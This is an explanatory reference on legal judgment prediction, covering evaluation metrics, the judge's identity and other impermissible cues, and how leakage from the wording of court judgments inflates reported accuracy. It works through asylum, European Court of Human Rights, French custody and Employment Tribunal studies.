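# Detecting Whether Accurate Outcome Predictors Rely on Impermissible Cues

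## What is an outcome predictor, and which cues must a judge ignore?

An outcome predictor is a model that takes information about a legal case and predicts how the court decides it. Researchers usually call this task legal judgment prediction. Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, trace it to the 1950s, when scholars applied regression to 26 factual elements to predict US Supreme Court decisions on the right to counsel. They used 14 cases to fit the method and 14 to test it. Data sets are now far bigger, and the outcome to predict varies with the court. It may be whether a state violated a human rights convention, which criminal charge applies, how long the prison term is, or whether a plaintiff gets what they asked for.

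Developers train most current predictors on a large number of decided cases and their outcomes, then test them on other cases with the outcomes hidden. *The legal prediction industry* (Bex and Prakken, 2020) sorts predictors by their input. Some use only features unrelated to the merits, such as the date of the decision and the lower court that first heard the case. One of these predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions correctly. Others use text and look for word combinations associated with one outcome or the other. A smaller group uses legally relevant factors marked by hand, such as whether the parties to a trade secrets dispute had signed a non-disclosure agreement. These predictors got 82% to 88% of trade secrets cases right and can produce explanations in terms a lawyer would recognise, but marking the factors is slow and is already a form of legal interpretation.

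In an invented case, Marta Kowal packs orders in a warehouse near Leeds. Her employer dismisses her after eleven absences in a year, most of them for back pain, without holding a meeting with her first. She brings a claim of unfair dismissal to the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark drawn from that tribunal's decisions, defines the prediction task as taking a set of facts and a set of claims and choosing one of four labels: claimant wins, claimant loses, claimant partly wins, or other. Many models also give each label a probability. For Kowal, the output might be 60% for a win, 25% for a loss, 10% for a partial win and 5% for other.

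The predictor outputs only the 60% figure, whereas a tribunal that finds for Kowal has to write down why, perhaps that a reasonable employer would have met her before dismissing her. The 60% could be based on the employer's failure to meet her, but it could also be based on the judge's name or a turn of phrase in the summary of the facts.

In machine learning, "prediction" means labelling a case the model has not seen, even if the court decided it ten years ago, whereas a lawyer means a statement about the future. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers presented as predicting court decisions and found only 12 whose data clearly existed before the decision. Most of the others took the facts from the judgment itself, which can reveal the outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, show what forecasting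 in the lawyer's sense requires. They followed 102,721 American civil cases, made a new forecast at each filing from the record up to that point, and excluded every document filed on or after the date of the final disposition.

### Accuracy, base rate and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases that a predictor gets right. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases with the most common outcome, because a predictor can match the base rate by guessing that outcome every time. Suppose 100 workers bring claims like Kowal's and 80 of them lose. A program that predicts "claimant loses" for everyone, without reading any of the claims, is right 80 times, so a trained model with 82% accuracy is only two percentage points better.

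Outcomes in real courts can be nearly as lopsided. Bex and Prakken point out that the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation in 76% of its cases on average, so always guessing "violation" would be slightly more accurate than a text-based model that scored 75%. They add that such a model may still have learned something, since always guessing "violation" never identifies a case without one.

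Macro-F1 is a score that picks up this difference. For each outcome one works out precision (of the cases the model gave this label, how many deserved it) and recall (of the cases that deserved the label, how many the model found). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of each outcome's F1 score, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Suppose the trained model correctly predicts 70 of the 80 losses and 12 of the 20 wins. It labels 22 cases as wins, 10 of them wrongly, so its precision for wins is 0.55 and its recall is 0.60.

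| | Always "claimant loses" | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses found (of 80) | 80 | 70 |
| Wins found (of 20) | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| F1 for losses | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1 for wins | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The two columns differ by 2 points in accuracy but by 29 points in macro-F1. The choice of score also matters in published work. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) tested a model on 2,091 Employment Tribunal cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 was 81.4 for wins, 81.8 for losses, 56.6 for partial wins and 41.1 for the 83 cases labelled "other". The unweighted average of these scores is about 65, but their average weighted by the number of cases with each outcome was 75.6.

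Base rates also differ between data sets from the same court. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, split Employment Tribunal judgments into individual claims and found 48.8% losses, 39.5% wins and 11.7% other outcomes, so always guessing "loss" would be right about half the time. In the American civil cases, Lera and colleagues got 61% of forecasts right, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". None of these scores shows how a model reached its answers, because a model that relies on the facts of Kowal's case could have the same accuracy and macro-F1 as one that relies on her judge's name.

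### Forecasting a court, studying it, and deciding for it

Whether a predictor may use the judge's name depends on what the prediction is for.

Kowal's employer has offered to settle, and her lawyer wants a forecast of the outcome to advise her whether to accept. Insurers setting aside reserves also want forecasts, as do litigation funders, who invest in lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. Bex and Prakken note that such a forecast need not rest on the merits at all. A company that is often in court gains even if the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the employee who used to make the estimate. If one judge upholds twice as many dismissal claims as another, a lawyer who ignores this gives worse advice. Lera and colleagues therefore gave their model the past record of each judge and law firm.

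A researcher may want to study how the court behaves, for example whether workers with similar cases fare differently before different judges. The judge's identity is then the subject of the study. Sójka and colleagues built their model for this purpose and included the judge's identity as an input. They describe the model as a diagnostic instrument rather than a decision-making tool. They are more wary of forecasting, and write that profiling individual judges for litigation strategy raises significant ethical concerns.

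French law is stricter than either group of researchers. Sójka and colleagues cite Article 33 of Law 2019-222 as a prohibition on the statistical analysis of judges' identity for prediction. While the bill was pending, a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described a ban on reusing judges' identity data to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Under that wording, the ban covers study as well as forecasting. The judge's name is relevant to both, but a legislature may still forbid its use.

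Using a predictor to advise or replace the decision-maker is different. Suppose the tribunal's own software shows the judge the 60% figure before Kowal's hearing, and the figure is high because this judge tends to find for claimants. If she gave it weight, she would be finding for Kowal because she usually finds for claimants. The parties could not argue for or against that reason, and she could not state it in her judgment.

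Some people want judges to have outcome predictors for the sake of consistency. Equal treatment is a legal principle, judges already look at their colleagues' decisions, and an accurate predictor might show what the normal decision would be. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) reply that accuracy on a test set is a frequency over many cases, while the judge has one case and knows much more about it. They compare this to drawing the top ball from an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue. Someone who knows only the proportions should expect red, but the 80% no longer helps once they learn that the red balls went in first and nobody mixed them. A judge who has read the file is in a similar position, and Bex and Prakken conclude that the only part of a prediction that should matter to her is a legal justification, if the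 predictor can give one.

Their earlier article has a further argument, which seems to me the stronger of the two once stripped of its medical setting.

A microscope can show whether a doctor or an algorithm has diagnosed skin cancer correctly, but an outcome predictor is checked only against what the court decided. If the tribunal wrongly rejects Kowal's claim and the model predicted the rejection, the prediction counts as accurate. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the predicted decisions are legally sound. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, accept a well-evaluated predictor that alerts lawyers to common errors in their briefs, but reject one that makes decisions or gives final recommendations to a decision-maker.

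### Four kinds of impermissible cue

An impermissible cue is information that helps predict the outcome but that a legitimate decision-maker may not use as a reason. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes such information as "statistically predictive but legally irrelevant, or even forbidden as decision criteria". It helps to distinguish four kinds, because they enter the data in different ways.

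**Who decides** covers the judge, the panel, and the court or office that hears the case. Kowal's rights do not depend on which of them is assigned the case.

A judge must ignore the parties' protected traits. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*, an international code for judges excerpted by the International Commission of Jurists, list race, colour, sex, religion, national origin, caste, disability, age, marital status, sexual orientation, and social and economic status as "irrelevant grounds". The list is open-ended and includes "other like causes".

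**Proxies for either.** A proxy is a feature that looks permissible but carries the same information as an impermissible cue. Kowal's surname suggests Polish origin, and the tribunal office narrows down who the judge can be. Home address is a harder example because it can carry information about a lawful reason and, in most cities, about race and wealth too. Bex and Prakken imagine a criminal judge who properly considers whether prison would cost the accused his job. Employment is correlated with residence, so a predictor trained on the judge's sentences will learn to use residence to predict prison. Yet no judge could tell a defendant that he is going to prison, and his accomplice is not, because he lives in the Bronx and his accomplice lives on the Upper East Side.

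A judge must ignore traces of how the record was written. Santosh and colleagues report that staff at the European Court of Human Rights draft the statement of facts during the proceedings but finalise it only after the court has reached its decision. Its length and stock phrases can therefore correlate with the result. Information that exists in the input only because the writer already knew the outcome is leakage. A summary saying that Kowal "failed to establish" something would be a clear example.

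These traces are no use to Kowal's lawyer or anyone else, because they come from the wording of a judgment that nobody has written yet. A model that relies on them is using a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the available data but is not what the task is about. The judge's name is also a shortcut if the model is supposed to assess the merits, but Kowal's lawyer can legitimately use it to forecast the outcome.

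Some cues are mixed, meaning that a judge may consider them for some purposes but not others. An asylum seeker's nationality is no reason to believe or disbelieve her, but it determines which country she would have to return to, and conditions there are legally relevant to her claim. Age is on the Bangalore list, but a tribunal hearing an age discrimination claim can hardly avoid considering it. If a prediction depends on a mixed cue, we also need to know how. For example, nationality might affect the prediction through conditions in the home country or through a general tendency to refuse people from there.

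### Predicting the outcome, influencing the court, driving the model

Suppose somebody counts the tribunal's decisions and finds that claimants with Polish surnames lose more often. Someone could easily make three different claims about this pattern, and people often confuse them.

The count supports the claim that *the cue predicts the outcome*. This claim is about the records, and it can be true for innocent reasons. For example, these claimants may be less likely to have a lawyer.

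The claim that *the cue influenced the court* is a causal claim about judges, and it needs much more evidence. Bex and Prakken mention the best-known dispute of this sort, over "hungry judges" whose strictness in parole cases appeared to vary with how close the hearing was to a meal break. Other researchers contest the finding. If weaker cases tend to come up just before the break, the time of the hearing will predict the decision even if hunger has no effect on the judges. Sójka and colleagues caution that what their own model learns about each judge captures correlations in the decisions and does not explain the judge's reasoning.

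The claim that *the model uses the cue* is about the predictor, and it can be true when either of the other two claims is false, or false when either is true. In the Bronx example, the judge gave no weight to residence, but a model trained on the judge's sentences may give it substantial weight. Conversely, a cue can predict outcomes while a model makes little use of it. Lera and colleagues found that the identities of judges and law firms added little to their forecasts once the model had the record and comparable earlier cases. They warn that this does not show that judges are unimportant, since judges' influence may already be present in the pleadings and in how similar cases ended.

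A model can even use a cue that no longer predicts the outcome. Bex and Prakken describe training data with many cases against one state from a period of uprising or civil war. The model may learn to associate that state's name with successful complaints, and keep using the name to make predictions after the fighting is over.

Court records can show that a cue predicts the outcome, and research on judges may show that it influenced them. Showing that a model uses the cue requires examining the model, and the rest of this reference explains how.

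## How well can outcomes be predicted from who decides the case?

The judge is the easiest impermissible cue to study, because court records usually list the judge's name in a separate field. A researcher can train a model on that field alone and count how many outcomes it predicts correctly. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, with American asylum cases, the European Court of Human Rights, French custody appeals and American civil lawsuits. Their models beat guessing, though mostly by less than the headline figures suggest, and only some of the results are good evidence that the judge affected the outcome.

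### American asylum cases

In the United States, an immigration judge can grant asylum to someone who fears persecution at home for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, tried to predict these decisions when the applicant learns the judge's name and the time and place of the first hearing, before anyone has heard evidence. To exclude later information, they checked whether each database field was available on that date. The inputs included the applicant's nationality and language, the hearing location, the date of the notice, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge, none of which describes what happened to the applicant.

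The data set held 602,500 records, and judges had granted asylum in 35% of them, so always guessing "denied" would be right 65% of the time. Dunn and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on four fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. They started with the judge's identifier as the only input, then retrained the model with more fields.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Points above base rate | AUC |
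|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71.5% | 6.5 | 0.74 |
| Judge, date | 73.2% | 8.2 | 0.77 |
| Judge, nationality | 76.4% | 11.4 | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality, date | 77.8% | 12.8 | 0.84 |
| All fields | 81.6% | 16.6 | 0.88 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen granted case a higher score than a randomly chosen denied one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Someone who always guesses "denied" gets 35 cases in 100 wrong. Knowing the judge reduces that to about 28, and knowing everything in the database reduces it to 18.

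Dunn and colleagues report 80% accuracy from judge and nationality alone in their abstract, but 76% in their results table. Only their model with all the fields exceeds 80%.

The judge accounts for only part of the 6.5 points, because most judges sit in a single court and the identifier therefore also reveals where the hearing takes place. A model given only the hearing location reached 67% accuracy. With the date added to each, accuracy was 73% for the judge's identifier and 70% for the location. The identifier is therefore three or four points more accurate than the location. Nationality adds more, but it is a mixed cue. Judges granted 53% of Chinese applications and 9% of Salvadoran ones, and part of that gap may have lawful reasons.

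Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used 492,903 hearings and 137 features, including the weather and the news. They predicted each year's outcomes with a model trained on all earlier years, and its accuracy reached 82% by 2013, against a base rate of about 75%. Over the full 27 years, their counts of correct and incorrect predictions give an accuracy of 78%, only three points above the base rate.

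Chen and Eagel's model also shows how easily a feature other than the judge's identifier can carry information about the judge. The identifier carried 0.7% of the total weight in the trained forest, while the judge's average grant rate carried 17.9%, so someone who looked only at the identifier would conclude that the judge hardly mattered to the model. The average is flawed, however, because Chen and Eagel calculated it from the judge's later decisions as well as earlier ones. Without such forward-looking features, accuracy averaged 79%.

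### The argument from random assignment

Suppose the judge in Marta Kowal's case upholds twice as many dismissal claims as a colleague. It is impossible to tell from the judge's record alone whether she may be more generous or the tribunal office may be sending her stronger claims.

If a lottery assigns cases, each judge receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, and the mixes become more alike as the number of cases grows. A large difference in results between judges must then come from the judges themselves, or from something that goes with them, such as the way they run a hearing, rather than from differences in their cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) compares this to a drug trial that assigns treatments at random, with judges in place of the treatments.

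TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared the denial rates of immigration judges within the same court over fiscal years 2012 to 2017. It left out judges with fewer than 100 decisions, because chance can strongly affect a rate based on few cases. Denial rates ranged from 9.4% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 10.9% to 98.7% in Newark. New York had 35 judges with rates between 3.0% and 58.5%. Some courts were much more uniform. In Batavia, New York, for example, the two judges denied 81% and 83%.

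In San Francisco, the most lenient judge grants asylum in 90.6% of cases and the strictest in 2.9%. If their cases come from the same pool, the first would grant asylum and the second would refuse it in at least 87.7% of them, the difference between the two rates. Two judges with identical rates may still disagree about which applicants deserve asylum, so the two judges in Batavia could differ on many individual cases.

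Knowing which judge decides a case can add little to predictive accuracy even when the judge has a very large effect on the outcome. TRAC's figures for San Francisco cover 6,922 decisions. Always guessing "granted" would have been right in 69% of them, and guessing each judge's more common outcome would have been right in 78%. Nearly all of that nine-point gain comes from two judges who denied about 95% or more of their cases. For 17 of the 21 judges, the best guess is "granted", whether the judge grants 58% of applications or 91%. That difference would matter a great deal to an applicant, but it doesn't change the guess, so it adds nothing to accuracy.

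The comparison must stay within one court, because randomly assigning cases in Newark doesn't make them resemble cases in El Paso. It should also stay within one period. TRAC pooled six years, so a judge who retired early and one who started late may have had different applicants. Dunn and colleagues note that cases are randomly assigned, but their accuracy figures pool courts nationwide and records from about 20 years, so random assignment supports only part of the gain they found.

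Cases must also be assigned to judges at random. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a study of asylum decisions in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta selected three judges with high grant rates and three with low ones. Vulnerable groups of claimants had gone disproportionately to the strict judges. When that happens, the judges' grant rates reflect their caseloads as well as their own effect on outcomes. Events after assignment can also bias the comparison. If defendants settle quickly whenever they are assigned a judge who favours plaintiffs, the cases left for that judge to decide are no longer a random sample.

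Even perfectly random assignment of cases identifies only the effect of the judge as a whole. It cannot show that a judge's gender or political party is responsible, because those traits are not randomly assigned to judges. It also cannot show which judge is right. The lenient judge in San Francisco may be granting weak claims, the strict one may be refusing good ones, or both may be happening.

### How much of the variation is due to judges?

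Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, analyzed nearly six million immigration proceedings and concluded that the political climate and the individual judge together explain 58.54% of the variability in asylum decisions. From this they inferred that outcomes depend mostly on these two factors and not on the merits.

The number does not support that conclusion. The paper compares each case with others that share its nationality, court and five-year period but come from a different political climate, meaning another party in the White House or a state that leaned the other way. The case's "partisanship" score is the share of those comparison cases that ended with the opposite decision. Suppose judges granted asylum in 10% of the comparison cases. If the judge in our case granted asylum, 90% of the comparison cases ended the other way, so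 the score is 0.9. If the judge denied it, the score is 0.1. Anyone given the score can therefore infer the decision, even if politics had no influence on it.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge this as leakage, but argue that the scores measure agreement with the decision, not the decision itself. That distinction makes little difference where denial is the norm, and the base rate in their data was 87%. They also had no information about the merits, so they could not show that the merits mattered less.

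Their measure of consistency between judges has a similar problem. On average, a judge agreed with 79% of the other judges who had ruled on similar cases, but two judges who each denied 87% of claims at random would agree 78% of the time. TRAC's comparisons within a court are much better evidence, as is a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office. Raman and colleagues report that this review found differences between judges even after controlling for the court and the type of case.

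### Surnames at the European Court of Human Rights

Zambrano also describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers gave a model only the surnames of the judges in each case. The model predicted with 65% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation.

Models given only the judges' surnames predicted outcomes with 65% accuracy, compared with an average of 75% for models that read the text of the same cases. Guessing would score 50%, because the researchers discarded violation cases at random for each article of the human rights convention until the two outcomes were equally common. The surnames would be little use for forecasting on the court's real caseload, since it finds a violation in most of the cases it admits. In cases about the right to an effective remedy, for example, there were 1,230 violations and 170 non-violations, so always guessing "violation" would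 be right 88% of the time.

The researchers also tested the model on the violation cases they had set aside, and it correctly predicted 79% of those involving the right to an effective remedy. Every case in that test had the same outcome, so a model that simply tended to predict "violation" would have done well.

Seven judges usually hear a case at this court, and one of them is always the judge elected for the state accused of the violation. The model can therefore often infer the accused state from the judges' surnames, and states differ in how often they violate a given right. Surnames also help to date the case, because judges serve limited terms. Zambrano takes the 65% as striking evidence that the judges matter, but some of it could come from information about the state and the date.

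The model's data did not include how individual judges voted. One Polish judge sat on panels that found no violation of the right to an effective remedy 38 times and a violation six times. The model learned to associate his name with non-violation of that right, although he may have dissented every time.

### French custody appeals

In his own study, Zambrano looks for the judge's influence in 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both in turn. He chose custody because the law gives judges so much discretion. The Civil Code lists considerations such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but does not rank them.

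A language model extracted the facts of each case, such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Zambrano then picked the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings each and replaced their names with dictionary words, because French law forbids profiling judges. He trained a specialist model on each judge's rulings and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. He reasoned that the specialists should have no advantage if judges apply the law uniformly. The best specialist reached a macro-F1 of 92.85, on a scale of 0 to 100, against 82.63 for the general model.

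These two numbers are a poor comparison because 92.85 is the highest of Zambrano's 78 specialist scores, one for each combination of 13 judges, three algorithms and two ways of rebalancing the outcomes. That model got three of its 63 test rulings wrong. With the other rebalancing, the same algorithm got six of the same 63 wrong and scored 86.54. The best of 78 scores on such small tests would look impressive even if no specialist had a real advantage.

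The general model's score of 82.63 also comes from a different set of cases. When Zambrano tested the general model on that judge's rulings, with the same algorithm and the second rebalancing, it scored 88.59, higher than the specialist model.

His less prominent results are stronger. When both models were tested on the same judge's rulings, the specialist model outperformed the other in 31 of 39 comparisons. With random forests, it did better for all 13 judges, by about five points on average. That pattern is hard to attribute to chance, but it may not come from how the judges decide.

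The judges sat in different cities, from Nancy to Saint-Denis in Réunion, and cases were not randomly assigned among those cities. A model trained on one judge's cases may therefore be learning about local families, local lawyers or the habits of the whole court. Two of the judges sat only in Caen, which allows a rough check. With all three algorithms, a model trained on the first judge's cases predicted the second judge's cases better than the general model did, as one would expect if the court mattered. But a model trained on the second judge's cases predicted the first judge's cases worse than the general model did, again with all three algorithms, so the check is inconclusive.

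Siblings are a more serious worry because Zambrano counted a separate ruling for each child. The judge with the record score made 311 rulings in 154 cases. The test set is a fifth of the rulings, which suggests that he split the data by child rather than by family. If so, many children in the test set had a brother or sister in the training data, usually with the same parents, facts and outcome. The specialist model would then have an unfair advantage on its own judge's cases, because the general model had trained on none of those families. That advantage would disappear on other judges' cases, and Zambrano reads such a drop as a sign of the judge's individual style. Repeating the experiment with siblings kept in the same set would show how much of the effect remains.

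The facts also came from the written decisions. If one judge habitually describes the losing parent as uninvolved, a model trained on that judge's decisions could learn the judge's writing habits instead of how the judge decides.

### Predicting judgments from early citations

American federal district courts come closer to the conditions the random-assignment argument needs. They assign civil cases at random, and the court in Minnesota does so with a virtual deck of cards, each with a judge's name on it. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, assembled 112,312 cases decided by 2,394 judges and first tested whether assignment was random. They sorted the cases into 18,355 groups by judge, decade and type of case. In under 1% of the groups, the judge had a suspicious share of that type of case.

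This is reassuring, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to find much. The lottery assigns cases within a district court, whereas Mahari and Lera compared each judge with the average for a circuit, a region that contains several district courts. Those courts presumably have different mixes of cases, so a sensitive test should have detected some of that difference even if every lottery was fair.

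They then asked whether the decisions judges cite early in their careers predict their later rulings. They counted each judge's citations to 2,403 much-cited precedents in the first tenth of the judge's cases. They compressed these counts into 30 numbers and used them to train a model to predict who won the judge's later cases. On test data with equal numbers of wins and losses, the model's most confident predictions were right more than 65% of the time.

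Some of the associations make legal sense. Judges who often cited *Celotex* and *Anderson*, two Supreme Court decisions that make it easier for defendants to end a case early, tended to rule against plaintiffs. But the model also received the date and the circuit, both of which help predict outcomes, so the result can't be attributed to the citations alone. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that a judge's court probably affects what the judge cites.

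Their most quoted finding is that citations significantly predict the decisions of 6% to 8% of judges, which they take as a sign that these judges systematically rely on factors outside the case. They tested the 224 judges who had enough test cases, and balanced each judge's cases so that plaintiffs won half. The model did significantly better than chance for 22 judges, when luck alone would produce about 11. Correcting for the number of judges tested gives the 6% to 8%.

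A judge's 30 citation numbers are the same in all of that judge's cases. On their own they would produce the same prediction each time, which would be right exactly 50% of the time when plaintiffs win half the cases. To do better for a single judge, the model must use something that changes from case to case, such as the date or the type of case. The results across all judges suggest that citations carry information about the judge, but the figure of 6% to 8% is much weaker evidence that particular judges are partial.

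### The realist reading and the reply

Legal realists hold that judges' own dispositions shape their decisions. Zambrano contrasts the slogan that law is "what the judge had for breakfast" with the older ideal of the judge as a mouthpiece of the law. Like Dunn and colleagues, he leans towards the realist reading. Dunn and colleagues report that the most predictable asylum judges held fewer hearings before deciding, which may mean they had made up their minds in advance. They admit that some of the predictability is mechanical, because a judge who denies nearly everyone is easy to predict however carefully the judge listens.

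Cases differ in ways the records leave out. An asylum database has no field for scars, forged documents or a story that changes under questioning, and Dunn and colleagues concede that such missing information may matter. Chen and Eagel found that about 40% of their model's errors were in one New York court's decisions on applicants from what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These errors clustered in the early 2000s, during the Second Congo War.

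The strength of this reply depends on whether courts assign cases to judges at random. It is a serious objection to the surname experiment, the custody study and any figure that pools courts across a country, but a weak one to the gaps between judges within San Francisco or Newark. If cases there go to judges at random, the scars and the forgeries are spread evenly among them. The realists therefore have a strong case for American asylum decisions in those years. That case does not automatically extend to other areas of law, since asylum often depends on whether a judge believes the applicant. Mahari and Lera cite several jurists who think that at least 90% of cases are easy, with little room for discretion.

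### Why this does not show what a text-based predictor uses

The asylum and surname models had few inputs besides the judge and some administrative details, so they had to use these to beat the base rate. A predictor given several pages of facts has much more information to use, so the judge's name may add little to its accuracy, as Lera and colleagues found. No model in Zambrano's study received the judge's identity as an input. Each specialist was trained on a single judge, so the name never varied.

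The gap in San Francisco is a good reason to suspect that any predictor trained on that court's decisions relies on the judge's identity. But a predictor could be accurate without using it, or could infer it from a judge's favourite phrase even if the inputs didn't include the judge's name.

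## How does the wording of court records give the result away?

Marta Kowal made her claim on a form called the ET1, and her employer replied on another, the ET3. A forecast made before the hearing would have to use documents like these, but researchers can rarely get them. Instead, they have to take the facts of her case from the tribunal's published judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding whether she had won.

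The judge wrote the judgment to justify the decision, and this affects the facts in it. Most obviously, the verdict may stay in the text, as in "the claim succeeds". A finding can also look like a fact, as when the judgment records that the tribunal did not accept Kowal's account of a phone call. Watson and colleagues treat such wording as an indirect giveaway.

The judge's selection of facts is harder to spot, because every sentence may be true. If Kowal loses because she filed her claim too late, the judge may write a page about dates and one line about her back pain. A model can learn from this that claims with many dates tend to fail. That pattern would not help before the hearing, when nobody knows what the judge will leave out.

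*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a case description into the facts that determine the judgment and everything else, including grammar and the judge's style. In law only the facts should affect the outcome, but style can still correlate with it in a particular set of cases. In one human-rights data set, even the word "represented" signalled the label. A model that learns such a pattern will pass the usual test, because the test cases come from the same court and writers, but it may do badly on cases written in a different style.

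Only 12 of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review clearly used material from before the decision. Kapoor and colleagues say that giving models text that contains the verdict is like teaching to the test. They add that accuracy is much lower in the few papers that do predict decisions, and that leakage affects hundreds of papers in other sciences.

References to the outcome can remain in the input even after researchers try to remove them. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues note in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that Aletras and colleagues' well-known 2016 model of the European Court of Human Rights still received passages of the court's reasoning that referred to the outcome. Medvedeva and colleagues propose calling a task "forecasting" only if the input existed before the decision, and "classification" otherwise. Classification can help to identify which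 facts the court treats as important, but working out a result that the court has already published has no practical use.

### The same cases, described earlier

Medvedeva and colleagues could measure the difference because the human rights court publishes a document about some cases years before deciding them. The document, which the court sends to the accused government, contains a summary of the applicant's account and questions such as whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The researchers trained models on these documents, then trained them again on the facts sections of the final decisions in the same cases. They tested each model on one year's decisions after training it on earlier years. The table gives macro-F1 for H-BERT, a neural language model adapted to long documents.

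| Year of decision | Facts from the final decision | Early document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| 2017 | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| 2018 | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| 2019 | 92 | 64 | 28 |
| 2020 | 56 | 60 | −4 |

The gap was largest in 2019, but 16 to 18 points is more typical. In 2018 the model was right in 68% of cases when it used early documents, against a base rate of 60%. In 2020 it was right in 62%, which is worse than always guessing "violation".

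On the final texts from 2020, H-BERT missed 62% of the violations, and nobody has explained why. The researchers checked the cases' length, vocabulary and mix of accused states, and found nothing unusual. Scores on the early documents fell only slightly that year, so the cases had probably not become much harder. A shortcut that stopped working could produce this pattern, but so could an undetected fault in the data.

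The gap in the other years is not purely a measure of leakage, because an early document gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts also cover the government's. To test whether length explained the gap, Medvedeva and colleagues cut the final texts to the length of the early ones. A simpler model based on word sequences scored about the same on the shortened texts. They concluded that the court's ruling affects how it words the facts. That is plausible, but two texts of equal length can differ in how much information they contain about the dispute.

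The "no violation" group also included applications that the court had found inadmissible on the merits. Their facts came from admissibility decisions, not judgments. A model could score well by telling the two kinds of document apart, without learning anything about human rights. This would also be leakage, but from how the researchers assembled the data.

Information about the result can also build up gradually before a decision. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study by Branting and colleagues, who predicted whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. Their best model had an F1 score of 52 using the complaint's text, and 70 once they added the codes that intake staff assign to each allegation. Staff assign these codes before the decision, so they are not leakage in the strict sense, but they contain an official's view of the complaint.

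The forecasts of American civil cases by Lera and colleagues show that the text may add little when later documents are excluded. A model with only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, got 58% of forecasts right. Adding the content of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were right at least 95% of the time, but only about one document in twenty produced such a forecast.

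Even a document written before the judgment offers no protection if the model was trained on the judgment. Large language models are trained on public text, which may include the decision itself or later commentary on it. Kapoor and colleagues give a programming example in which the original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy competition problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A model could likewise do better on court decisions that were in its training data, and removing words from the input would not prevent this.

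### The Employment Tribunal study

Watson and colleagues had no early documents, so they looked for leakage in text from the judgments. They split 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims, because a tribunal may uphold Kowal's claim of unfair dismissal and reject her claim for holiday pay. For each claim, the predictor received two texts that language models had extracted from the judgment. One described the claim in about six words, such as "discrimination due to age", and the other summarised the facts in about 80.

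The summaries of the facts came from *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, which used instructions designed to keep the outcome out of them. Even so, for 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%), at least one of two annotators marked the claim as revealing the result. A language model also used the full judgments to label the 32,030 training claims as wins, losses or other outcomes, while a human expert labelled the test claims.

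The best model that is easy to inspect uses only three-word phrases. For each outcome, it learns a weight for each of the 5,000 most frequent phrases, then adds up the weights of the phrases in a claim. It scored 62.27 macro-F1. DeepSeek, a large language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. Two legal experts who read the same short texts scored about 51.

Every model except one that used single words did better on the claims that the annotators had marked as leaky. Watson and colleagues suggest that it takes several words to reveal a result. In this tribunal, for example, "dismissed" on its own could mean that an employer dismissed a worker or that a judge dismissed a claim.

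They then asked DeepSeek to pick out which of the 5,000 phrases might disclose the outcome, without showing it their weights. It chose 200, or 4%, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". These were more likely than the rest to have very large weights. For example, "claimant failed to" counted towards a loss and "unauthorised deduction from" towards a win. The researchers used the 200 phrases in three interventions.

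| Condition | Phrases in training | Phrases at test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Suspect phrases only | 200 | 200 | 56.07 |
| Masked at test | All 5,000 | 4,800 | 60.85 |
| Masked and retrained | 4,800 | 4,800 | 61.62 |

Training a model on the suspect phrases alone tests whether they are sufficient to predict the result. That model scored 56.07, while always guessing "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole data set, so the 200 phrases contain a lot of information about the result. The full model may not use them, however, because it has 4,800 other phrases available.

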